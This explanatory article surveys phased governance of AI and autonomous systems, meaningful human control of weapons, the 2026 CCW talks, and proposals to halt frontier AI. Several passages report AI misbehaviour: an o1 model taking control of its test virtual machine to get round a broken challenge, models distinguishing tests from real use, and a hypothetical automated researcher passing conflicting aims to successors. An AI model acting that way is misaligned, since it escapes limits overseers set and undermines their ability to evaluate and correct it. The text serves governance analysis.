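# Phased governance of autonomous systems and AI under human control

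## What is a phased governance framework?

A phased governance framework is a set of rules that divides the development or use of a technology into successive phases, each with its own limits and a test for leaving it. Drug regulators, for example, have long required companies to give a new compound to a few dozen people before giving it to thousands. In recent years researchers, governments and AI developers have proposed similar arrangements for autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a delivery robot that picks its own route and a software agent that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines an AI agent as an AI that plans toward goals, adapts over many steps and acts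 on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight".

Human-in-the-loop control is at the other end. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an arrangement in which people review and approve actions before the system executes them. Frameworks for autonomous systems usually start near that end and move away from it as evidence accumulates. They move slowly because of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Phases ease the dilemma because some evidence about a system comes only from using it, and using it with limited permissions produces that evidence at a small risk.

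### The six parts

Frameworks vary enormously in length and ambition, but a reader can take any of them apart by looking for the same six things:

1. the scope, or which systems, firms and activities the rules cover;
2. the limits, or what each phase forbids;
3. the powers that people hold in each phase to direct, stop or correct the system;
4. the advancement criterion, or what someone has to show, and to whom, before the next phase may begin;
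5. the person or body that decides whether the evidence meets the criterion;
6. the rollback rule, or what sends the system back to an earlier, stricter phase after an incident or new evidence.

Suppose a firm wants to run delivery robots on a city's pavements. The city's rules cover every riderless pavement vehicle under 50 kilograms, and they treat a robot with new navigation software as a new robot. The transport office decides whether the fleet moves to each new phase, using logs that its own inspectors check. If a robot puts anyone in hospital, the whole fleet returns to supervised trials that day and stays there until the office accepts an explanation of the cause. The other three parts change from phase to phase.

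| Phase | What it forbids | What people can do | Advancement criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised trials | More than ten robots; work after dark | An attendant walks beside each robot with a stop button | 5,000 km without injuring anyone; attendants step in less than once per 100 km |
| One district | Leaving the district; crossing main roads | Remote operators, each watching at most five robots, can halt or steer any of them | 100,000 km without injuring anyone; operators stop a robot within two seconds in surprise drills |
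| Whole city | Streets without pavements; speeds above 6 km/h | Operators as before; a city official can halt the entire fleet | None, but the permit lapses after two years unless the office renews it |

The distance a robot covers without injuring anyone determines which injury rates can be ruled out. If injuries happen at random at a steady rate *r* per kilometre, the chance of covering *n* kilometres without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So 5,000 kilometres without an injury rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates worse than about one per 1,700 km, while 100,000 kilometres rule out rates worse than about one per 33,000 km. An attendant who catches every mistake also hides what the robot would have done alone, which is why interventions are counted.

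The operators' powers are easy to overrate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "control" to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, which a person with five screens and a stop button can arguably do. Meaningful human control also requires that people understand the system well enough, and have enough time and power, to direct it and answer for what it does.

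Rollback deserves the same scrutiny, because a framework that only moves forward treats every past approval as correct. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) proposes states for high-stakes AI systems that range from deployable through conditional and restricted deployment to blocked, with movement in both directions. A system whose performance becomes unstable for some subgroup of people moves to a state that requires repair and can return after reassessment. A firm can roll back a system it still holds, for example by returning robots to the depot, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it.

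### Terms from AI development

Limits on general-purpose AI have to be based on something harder to see than a district that city officials can draw on a map, and the usual options need some explanation.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model. A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly using examples. Engineers count the calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. For language models, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training text, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

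A compute threshold is a limit in these units. Developers can estimate how much compute training will use before it starts. The largest training runs also need big data centres, whose operators may notice them, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?*, a study of drug-style licensing for AI. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, such as letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. Two models on the same side of a threshold can therefore have quite different abilities.

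A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for compute or size. Under this definition, the boundary shifts as AI advances and also depends on the tools and permissions a system has. This makes sense for engineering but is awkward for law, because someone has to keep updating which models a rule covers.

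In phased frameworks, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. The essay *Four Phases of AGI* divides AI development into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent systems, with the last phase starting at the point where AI would dominate humanity in a struggle for power. In the United States, the term has also had a broader meaning since September 2026, when an executive order rebranded AI in general as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

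Recursive self-improvement is when AI designs and builds its own more capable successors, in the full case without people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) contrasts two agents to show where it begins. One makes code run faster on AI chips, and its choices affect only efficiency. The other, the "automated AI researcher" that leading companies hope to build, could shape how its successor learns and how that successor is evaluated. If such a researcher's aims conflicted with its developer's, it could pass them on. In a phased framework, a system that improves itself quickly might also gain several phases' worth of capability between one review and the next. The paper says it is especially important to measure the compute that agents may use at their own discretion, because experiments consume it and progress depends on it.

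### Three things that can be phased

The delivery robot is an example of phasing one system's permissions. The machine stays much the same, but the rules let it go to more places with fewer people watching it. Autonomy levels for vehicles are another example, as is the four-stage scheme for software agents in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026). An agent first advises people on their decisions, then shares planning and execution with them, later carries out narrow tasks alone under human review, and finally works with wider freedom inside boundaries that people can audit. Cheng and colleagues want each advance to depend on demonstrated reliability, alignment and safety "rather than assumptions of readiness". They identify the right kind of evidence but do not specify how much is enough, and their worked example, an agent that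 answers customers' email, is an illustration rather than a trial.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the same principle to AI that conducts research, and adds that an apparently safe model can become dangerous when connected to unrestricted tools or laboratory equipment. Permissions therefore have to cover the model, its tools and its access together.

A framework can instead limit, in phases, how capable a system developers may build. This is a much heavier restriction, and the argument for it is that a model can do harm before its release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug sits on a shelf, where few people would bother to steal it, whereas thieves can copy a model's weights and rivals can develop something similar. In the version sketched in *Four Phases of AGI*, developers would estimate the level of general capability at which deploying a system with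 the wrong aims would be disastrous, and stay below it. They would use the systems they had, invest in safety techniques that raise that level, and go past it only after considerable progress on alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend. The essay concedes that nobody yet knows how to measure general intelligence beyond the human range, or how to predict reliably what a model will be able to do before training it. *A Narrow Path* also limits capability in phases, with governments first halting the most dangerous development and later allowing it to resume.

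Many developers' policies instead set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger stricter safeguards or a halt. Bengio and colleagues call such rules if-then commitments. An if-then commitment lets the developer continue until a test result stops it, whereas an advancement criterion makes the developer wait until it has proved something. This difference determines who bears the risk when the tests are poor.

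Finally, a society can set up its institutions in phases. *The Last Vote* (2025) argues that comprehensive AI governance cannot be introduced all at once, because agencies lack technical capacity, industry resists, and the public gives the issue little attention before a crisis. It proposes a first phase of up to 24 months, with pilot projects in low-risk, visible settings whose results would inform later phases. The fifth part of any framework cannot be completed without institutions, since a city with no transport office, for example, has nobody to read the robots' logs.

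All of these differ from a law whose articles merely take effect on different dates. If the evidence never arrives, a phased framework stays in its current phase, whereas under a timetable the next article applies anyway. Plans that use the word "phase" are often timetables. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), a design for software that polices a company's AI systems, has three phases. The software only observes in months 1 to 3, logs decisions without blocking anything in months 3 to 6, and enforces them in months 6 to 12. Each phase has something to deliver, but the calendar determines when the next one starts. The controls also tighten around AI systems that are already running, whereas a phased framework would loosen them as a system earned trust.

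### Drug trials and biosafety levels

AI frameworks draw mostly on two older systems. One is the testing of new drugs in people, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees in the United States. *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, gives the usual numbers. Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs move on to the next phase. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and about a third of drugs move on. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 people over one to four years, and 25 to 30% of drugs move on. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. A fourth phase follows approval, and the FDA can delay or stop a trial by placing a clinical hold on it.

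Drug regulation offers AI governance a model that combines compulsory testing with a regulator's veto, which Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation. It changes firms' behaviour well before the regulator decides, because a firm tests more when the regulator's standards are stricter than its own. The regulator can also reverse an approval by pulling a drug from the market. *Certified Safe* (2024) applies this model to frontier AI as a sequence of approval gates, from before training to after deployment, and also borrows from aircraft certification.

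The comparison with drug approval fails in several places. Retraining a model slightly or connecting it to new software may change its risks, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same. Doctors know to check for liver damage, but the list of things that could go wrong with a frontier model is open-ended, and many of them have no known probability. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which a drug cannot do. Drug regulation itself has gaps after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. They treat the question of whether the approval model fits AI as one for research, and expressly decline to call it impossible.

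Opponents object to the delay. The commentary *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that approval would hold up countless harmless uses of models, which are often replaced within 10 to 15 months. A Phase 3 drug trial alone can take longer than that. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that officials would use approval to punish companies they dislike. The concern about delay applies most to long trials before release, and less to schemes that let a system operate within narrow limits while evidence is collected.

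Biosafety levels offer a different lesson, which is to match containment to hazard. *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US health-preparedness agency ASPR, describes four levels. The lowest requires basic laboratory practice and no special equipment. The highest, for agents that can cause life-threatening disease with no vaccine or therapy, requires isolated zones and either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. The level depends on a risk assessment of the particular experiment, so the same organism can require different levels in different work, as the trade magazine Lab Manager explains. The lesson applies well to AI because the same model may answer questions in one place and operate machinery in another.

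In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and higher levels required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. Anthropic was to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards. It left level 4 and above undefined, and warned that AI lacked the relative stability of the biosafety system. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) adds that biosafety levels stop at four, and that an open-ended scale may create a false sense that safeguards can always grow along with capability. Anthropic has since moved away from the levels, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) moves them to an appendix of notes.

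Biosafety levels also offer no model for an advancement criterion, because a laboratory's level depends on the containment its work requires, not on its record of good behavior. In the United States, the levels do not have the force of regulation by themselves. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which defines them, describes itself as advisory.

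## What is meaningful human control, and why demand it?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that choose their own targets. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, first used it in a 2013 report on the United Kingdom's policy, as Horowitz and Scharre recount in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). The group wanted operators to have adequate information about the target area, why an object was proposed as a target, the mission's aim and the weapon's effects. It also wanted a person to start each attack by a deliberate act, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack to be accountable for the outcome.

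The word "meaningful" is there because a person can fire every shot without deciding anything. In an example that Horowitz and Scharre take from earlier writers, someone sits in a room and presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on.

### How much control is enough?

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, proposed a very demanding standard. It asked that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off any attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that armies have fought without full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Armies have hardly ever met this standard, so it cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

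Horowitz and Scharre reason from weapons already in service. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have seconds to decide. At least 30 countries own systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or planes without a person triggering each interception, though someone watches and can switch the system off. Horowitz and Scharre count both cases as meaningful control and draw three requirements from them. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions, know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the action is lawful, and be trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control.

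Heather Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats that she wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever, and a person who presses "fire" at a computer's prompting, without understanding, does not exercise control in any real sense. Roff and Moyes go on to name four elements:

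- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting;
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

"Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. For systems that act faster than any person can, Roff and Moyes make the significant concession that another system or process may intervene instead.

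The two proposals differ on how often a person has to judge. Roff and Moyes want a human legal judgement for every attack, so that a weapon may not go on to its next attack without a new order. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether control belongs in the rules of engagement, in the order for a particular attack or in the design of the weapon. How often Roff and Moyes would require a new judgement depends on the meaning of "attack", which can cover several targets and has no agreed limits in distance or duration. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy every radar in a province over a week might call that one attack.

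### Tracking and tracing

These definitions fit soldiers better than they fit the makers of cars or delivery robots. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more general account. They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They derived two conditions from this theory, tracking and tracing.

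Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Suppose a city wants its pavements to be passable for everyone, but a delivery robot waiting for a customer blocks the only dropped kerb in the street, and a man in a wheelchair cannot cross. The robot fails the tracking condition, even though it has hit nobody and its remote operator has a working stop button, because nothing in its software responds to the city's aim of keeping pavements passable. Engineers could fix this by designing the robot to keep kerbs clear, which would increase human control in this sense even though the operator would intervene less.

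Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and its possible effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the robot's sensors miss thin objects such as dog leads, and it drags one along and injures the dog's owner. The engineers knew of the weakness but assumed that the delivery firm would avoid parks. The firm's managers never read the manual, and the operator, hired a week earlier, had no way of knowing. Tracing fails here, even though logs record the robot's every movement, because nobody both understood the risk and recognised that they could rightly be held responsible for it.

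A system can meet one condition without the other. An engineer who lays a landmine may understand it perfectly and accept responsibility for it, but the mine will explode whether a soldier or a child steps on it. The account also leaves open which reasons are relevant, which is a hard question because designers, operators and passers-by have different ones. In a phased framework, whoever writes the limits for each phase has to decide.

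Researchers have since tried to turn the two conditions into things an inspector could check. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) proposed four properties. First, people state explicitly the situations in which the system may morally operate, and the system stays within them. Second, the people and the machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other. Third, the responsible people have ability and authority that match their responsibility. Fourth, each of the machine's actions is clearly linked to a person who knows that they are responsible. In 2025, the transport researcher Simeon Calvert added operating principles meant for any field and a framework that arranges the people and processes around a machine by how close they are to it. For the delivery robot, that would mean checking the operator, the firm, the software engineers and the transport office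 separately, since each can respond to different reasons and answer for different faults.

### Four arguments for demanding it

Much of the demand comes from fear of a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Writers on weapons often call this an accountability gap. Andreas Matthias described the problem for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. People normally blame someone for a harm if that person controlled what happened and could have foreseen it. Suppose a weapon passes its tests, a commander sends it to a suitable place, and it mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. The engineers could not have foreseen that particular mistake, the commander did not choose the bus as a target, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Existing law may not close the gap. Roff and Moyes note that commanders are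 responsible for failing to prevent a subordinate's crimes only if they have "effective control" over that subordinate.

But the law often makes people pay for harm without proof that they were at fault. A manufacturer compensates the owner of a kettle that explodes, and a state could do the same for the victims of its weapons. Insisting on a responsible human can even make matters worse, by turning the operator into what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a machine they barely controlled. Defenders can answer that compensation does not establish who did wrong, as a war crimes trial must. Roff has suggested an intermediate standard that treats the weapon like the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, so that a commander would answer for failing to train and look after it. The tracing condition also protects the operator,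 since a person who could not have understood the system does not satisfy it. So the responsibility gap is a good reason to require an informed and identifiable person, but a weaker reason to require that person to approve every shot.

Another argument for human control comes from the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain, and to take precautions. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions assigns these precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that humans must exercise judgement over each attack. The facts behind that judgement change quickly, and a street that was empty when a commander launched a weapon may hold a market a few hours later.

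Horowitz and Scharre ask what requiring meaningful human control would add if a future weapon could obey all the existing rules. They also warn that, without a definition, the phrase risks becoming "an empty platitude", and a prosecutor could hardly convict an officer for failing to meet so vague a standard. Roff and Moyes respond that the word "meaningful" marks what states still have to define. They add that a duty merely to obey the law is no more definite, because terms such as "attack" can stretch as technology changes. Their reply works only if someone supplies the definition, because an officer cannot apply "meaningful" on its own but can apply a rule that limits a weapon to attacking military vehicles within ten square kilometres for two hours.

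The safety concern is that a faulty weapon could repeat a mistake against every similar target until somebody stops it, whereas a soldier who misreads a situation may kill the wrong people once. One objection is that machines may err less often than people, who get tired, frightened and angry. The United States told the November 2026 weapons conference that properly used autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

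A weapon that makes fewer wrongful strikes on average than soldiers can still be safer with a human supervisor. Suppose soldiers strike wrongly in 1 of every 100 engagements and the weapon in 1 of every 500, so that 1,000 engagements bring ten wrongful strikes by soldiers and two by the weapon. The weapon's average could come from software that never errs in 99 of 100 versions but strikes wrongly a fifth of the time in the remaining one. An army that installed the faulty version would commit 200 wrongful strikes in 1,000 engagements. If a supervisor halted the weapon after ten, the average across all versions would fall from two wrongful strikes to 0.1, compared with ten for soldiers.

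The safety argument for human control is weakest where it relies on the supervisor. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot air-defence system, which had a human crew but still shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War in 2003, killing the pilots. Experiments also give reason for caution about human overseers. The safety argument therefore supports whatever arrangement produces the fewest and smallest disasters, which might be a time limit or an automatic cut-out instead of a person watching.

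The last argument is that people should make some decisions no matter how well a machine could make them. The philosopher Peter Asaro and the late UN investigator Christof Heyns both made versions of this argument about killing. On this view, weighing a stranger's life against a military advantage is a moral judgement, and a machine is not a moral agent. The person who dies is therefore owed a decision by someone able to understand what killing them means and to refuse.

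It is hard to see what the victim gains from having a human make the decision to kill. An artillery shell does not deliberate over its victims, and soldiers have killed out of hatred or boredom. If a machine would spare more civilians, keeping it off the battlefield for the sake of their dignity means that more of them will die. A defender can reply that the duty rests on those who kill, and that someone chose the shell's target and when to fire. This is a serious reply, but it does not prevent any extra deaths, and whoever gives it should be ready to say how many they would accept to uphold the principle.

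This disagreement affects how people should design a phased framework. Better tests, clearer chains of responsibility and a good record in service can weaken the other three arguments, so an advancement criterion can take those arguments into account. But no test result can show that a decision does not belong to people, so anyone who accepts this fourth argument needs a framework in which people still decide in the final phase. The argument matters far more for killing someone or sending them to prison than for choosing a delivery route.

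### Control over a weapon's life

A person with three seconds to veto a shot has little control at that moment, but other people may have exercised a lot beforehand. Roff and Moyes therefore look for control before, during and after the use of force. The United States Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, as Horowitz and Scharre summarise it, contains many measures for control before force is used: hardware and software safeties, realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits, protection against tampering, and training. An imaginary gun that shoots down small drones over a military airfield shows how control can be divided.

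| Stage | Who exercises control | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers and procurement officials | Make the gun physically unable to fire towards the ground, and have it ignore anything larger than a small drone |
| Testing | Testers who did not build it | Fly decoys, birds and model aircraft past it, and pay a rival team to fool it |
| Authorisation | The base commander | Closes the airspace and switches the gun on for one night |
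| Use | A trained operator | Watches the gun's chosen targets, vetoes shots and can shut it down |
| Review | Investigators | Compare the logs with what the gun hit, and withdraw permission if they cannot explain a shot |

Most of the control here is in the first three rows. That is reasonable for a gun with a narrow job in a closed space, but it would be inadequate for a weapon that moves around a city. Roff and Moyes reject the idea that orders from senior commanders far from an attack can replace control over that individual attack.

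Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, offer a way of deciding how strict control should be during use. They want people to act as a safeguard against malfunction, to carry accountability and to make the moral decisions. They build on a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most to least human control:

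1. a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack;
2. the system offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them;
3. the system selects a target and a person has to approve it;
4. the system selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it;
5. the system selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make strict human control the default. States could agree on exceptions based on what a weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, they could require only a human veto over defensive systems that stop incoming projectiles. The case for an exception gets weaker, and the required control gets stricter, as a weapon is allowed to search more widely, stay out longer or attack people.

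The delivery-robot scheme, by contrast, lets robots gain territory and lose attendants at the same time, because a city that has watched its robots cover 100,000 kilometres has learned something about how they behave on pavements. An army has much less evidence about its weapons, because peacetime trials cannot reproduce an enemy who is trying to deceive them, and collecting the missing data in a war is unacceptable. Until someone finds a better source of evidence, greater autonomy in weapons has to come with more supervision.

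### The weapons conference of November 2026

States have argued about these questions since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

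The experts finished in early September 2026. An agency report in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to 日本時事新聞, the elements cover weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening, but not cases where the people behind an attack choose the specific target and the timing. Under these elements, armies should keep such weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to shut the weapons down where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine. These are recognisably the ideas of the previous decade, and several are specific enough for an officer to follow.

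But they do not ban anything. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, complained that the experts had merely restated general principles. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave in ways their users cannot predict. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

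The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their seventh review conference, and most wanted to begin negotiating a treaty. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Fewer states supported a binding text. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

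Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. The United States preferred a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The conference papers, as 日本時事新聞 reports them, show how far apart the proposals were.

| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
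|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Another proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

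The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal. The final document does not name the objectors, and what is known about them comes from journalists and campaigners. According to Jurist, Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report in which diplomats said that Russia had deliberately filibustered, whereas the American delegates had looked for a compromise. The same account lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, so the resistance went well beyond the two countries that drew most of the blame. The parties could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure.

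On Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session, delegates settled for a two-year mandate. The expert group is to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, and to recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. This is some progress, because the group's previous task was only to collect elements. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward (release reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

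The experts next meet on 1 March 2027. They also decide by consensus, so any state that blocked a treaty mandate in November can also block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028. Even if a protocol were adopted, it would bind only the states that joined it. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, often cited as the model because it came before anyone had used such weapons in war, had 111 parties in May 2026, 17 fewer than the convention itself.

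## How would governments halt AI development and reopen it in phases?

The states that met in Geneva argued about one class of weapon. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to go much further by stopping companies from building the most powerful AI and letting them resume only under agreed conditions. Three plans describe in detail how this would work. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote the essay *Keep the Future Human*. Later that year, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

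All three plans assume that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so whoever builds it may lose control of it, and everyone may die. If so, nobody can win a race to build it. Anyone who thinks the danger is remote will find the plans far too burdensome, however well designed. The details matter to people who take the danger seriously and want to know whether a halt could work and how it would end.

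### *A Narrow Path*, Phase 0: Safety

ControlAI's plan begins with Phase 0, in which countries would immediately set up laws and institutions to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence for 20 years.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and the plan's lead author, explained the 20-year figure in an October 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called it a forcing function, because an author who names 20 years has to check whether the measures together would hold for that long. Nobody can check a plan that only promises to reduce risk. The length also allows for the delays Miotti expected as governments passed national rules, negotiated international ones and funded a new science of what AI can do. He also expected superintelligence within 3 to 15 years, so the halt would have to begin before most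 of this was in place.

Phase 0 relies on four prohibitions. "No AIs improving AIs" comes first because it protects the others. A system that can redesign itself or design a successor may get around any limit people have put on it. ControlAI applies this ban only to "found systems", meaning programs that developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand, because banning all software that improves software would be absurd. For Miotti, it would be a clear violation if GPT-4 gave considerable help in developing GPT-5, but he would allow an AI to transcribe the developers' meetings and Nvidia to use AI to design chips.

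The line between those cases is hard to draw. The blogger starship006 (2024) points out in *Note 1* that *A Narrow Path* bars AIs from "a major role" in improving AIs but lets an AI assistant correct typos. Many programmers have an assistant write a whole function and then edit it. They could have written it themselves more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the assistant must save before its role becomes major. starship006 expects any workable version of the rule to be either too strict for developers to accept or too weak to be useful. When the plan was presented on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors answered a similar complaint by saying that the definition of found systems leaves most software untouched. A reader replied that it covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. Miotti would leave the hard cases to the courts. Most laws work this way, but developers now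 use AI for so much of their programming that hard cases would make up a good part of an ordinary working day.

The prohibition on breakout covers systems that can leave the environment their developers put them in. Miotti's example is OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a broken, unsolvable challenge in a 2024 security test. The model gained control of the virtual machine around the challenge, started a fresh copy of the challenge and solved that. It did not get out of the server, but it crossed one boundary that was supposed to hold. ControlAI would put the burden of proof on the company. A developer that finds this ability in a model would have to remove or contain it, or give up the model.

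An AI is "unbounded" if its developer cannot say in advance what it will be unable to do. AI developers often discover what a model can do after releasing it, whereas engineers calculate how many cars a bridge will carry before building it. ControlAI would therefore require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Making this case is fairly easy for a program that has learned only from cancer scans and produces only text about them. It is much harder for a chatbot, but Miotti thinks it is possible in principle, for example if the developer can show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model did not learn any elsewhere.

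The fourth prohibition is on superintelligence itself. A ban on something that nobody can measure needs a stand-in, and ControlAI uses licences. Its filing to the White House science office, ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), proposes three:

- a training licence for any developer who wants to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which requires a plan for managing the risks and procedures for shutting the system down;
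- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that run at more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which requires them to track their hardware and know their customers;
- an application licence for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the product closely resembles one already licensed and adds no significant capability.

A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion word fragments would fall just below the threshold for a training licence. Roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, can reach 10¹⁷ FLOP per second at the precision usual in training. At that rate a data centre would need 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold, so a firm cannot quickly train a large model in a data centre too small to need a licence.

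Miotti compares this delay to nuclear breakout time, the time a country would need to build a bomb after deciding to cheat. He wants to cap each data centre's total computing power, so that anyone cheating would have to smuggle in chips and still wait years for a result. Ten small data centres that pooled their chips could cut a three-year wait to about four months. Miotti responds that chips exchange data constantly during training and work inefficiently when they are far apart, and that monitoring and sanctions should deal with anyone who tries it anyway.

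ControlAI also proposes a backstop for models that become very capable on little compute. Testers would give AIs the same tasks as remote workers, and a model that outperformed the workers would be treated as having crossed the compute threshold. This capability threshold is arguably the most useful idea in Phase 0 because it measures something close to what ControlAI fears, though somebody would still have to choose the tasks and the workers.

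Each country would have its own regulator. For the United States, ControlAI proposed turning the AI Safety Institute into an independent agency led by commissioners from both parties and funded partly by fees from the companies. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief written for any country, proposes a regulator that can also withdraw a developer's licences, delete its systems and pursue it criminally.

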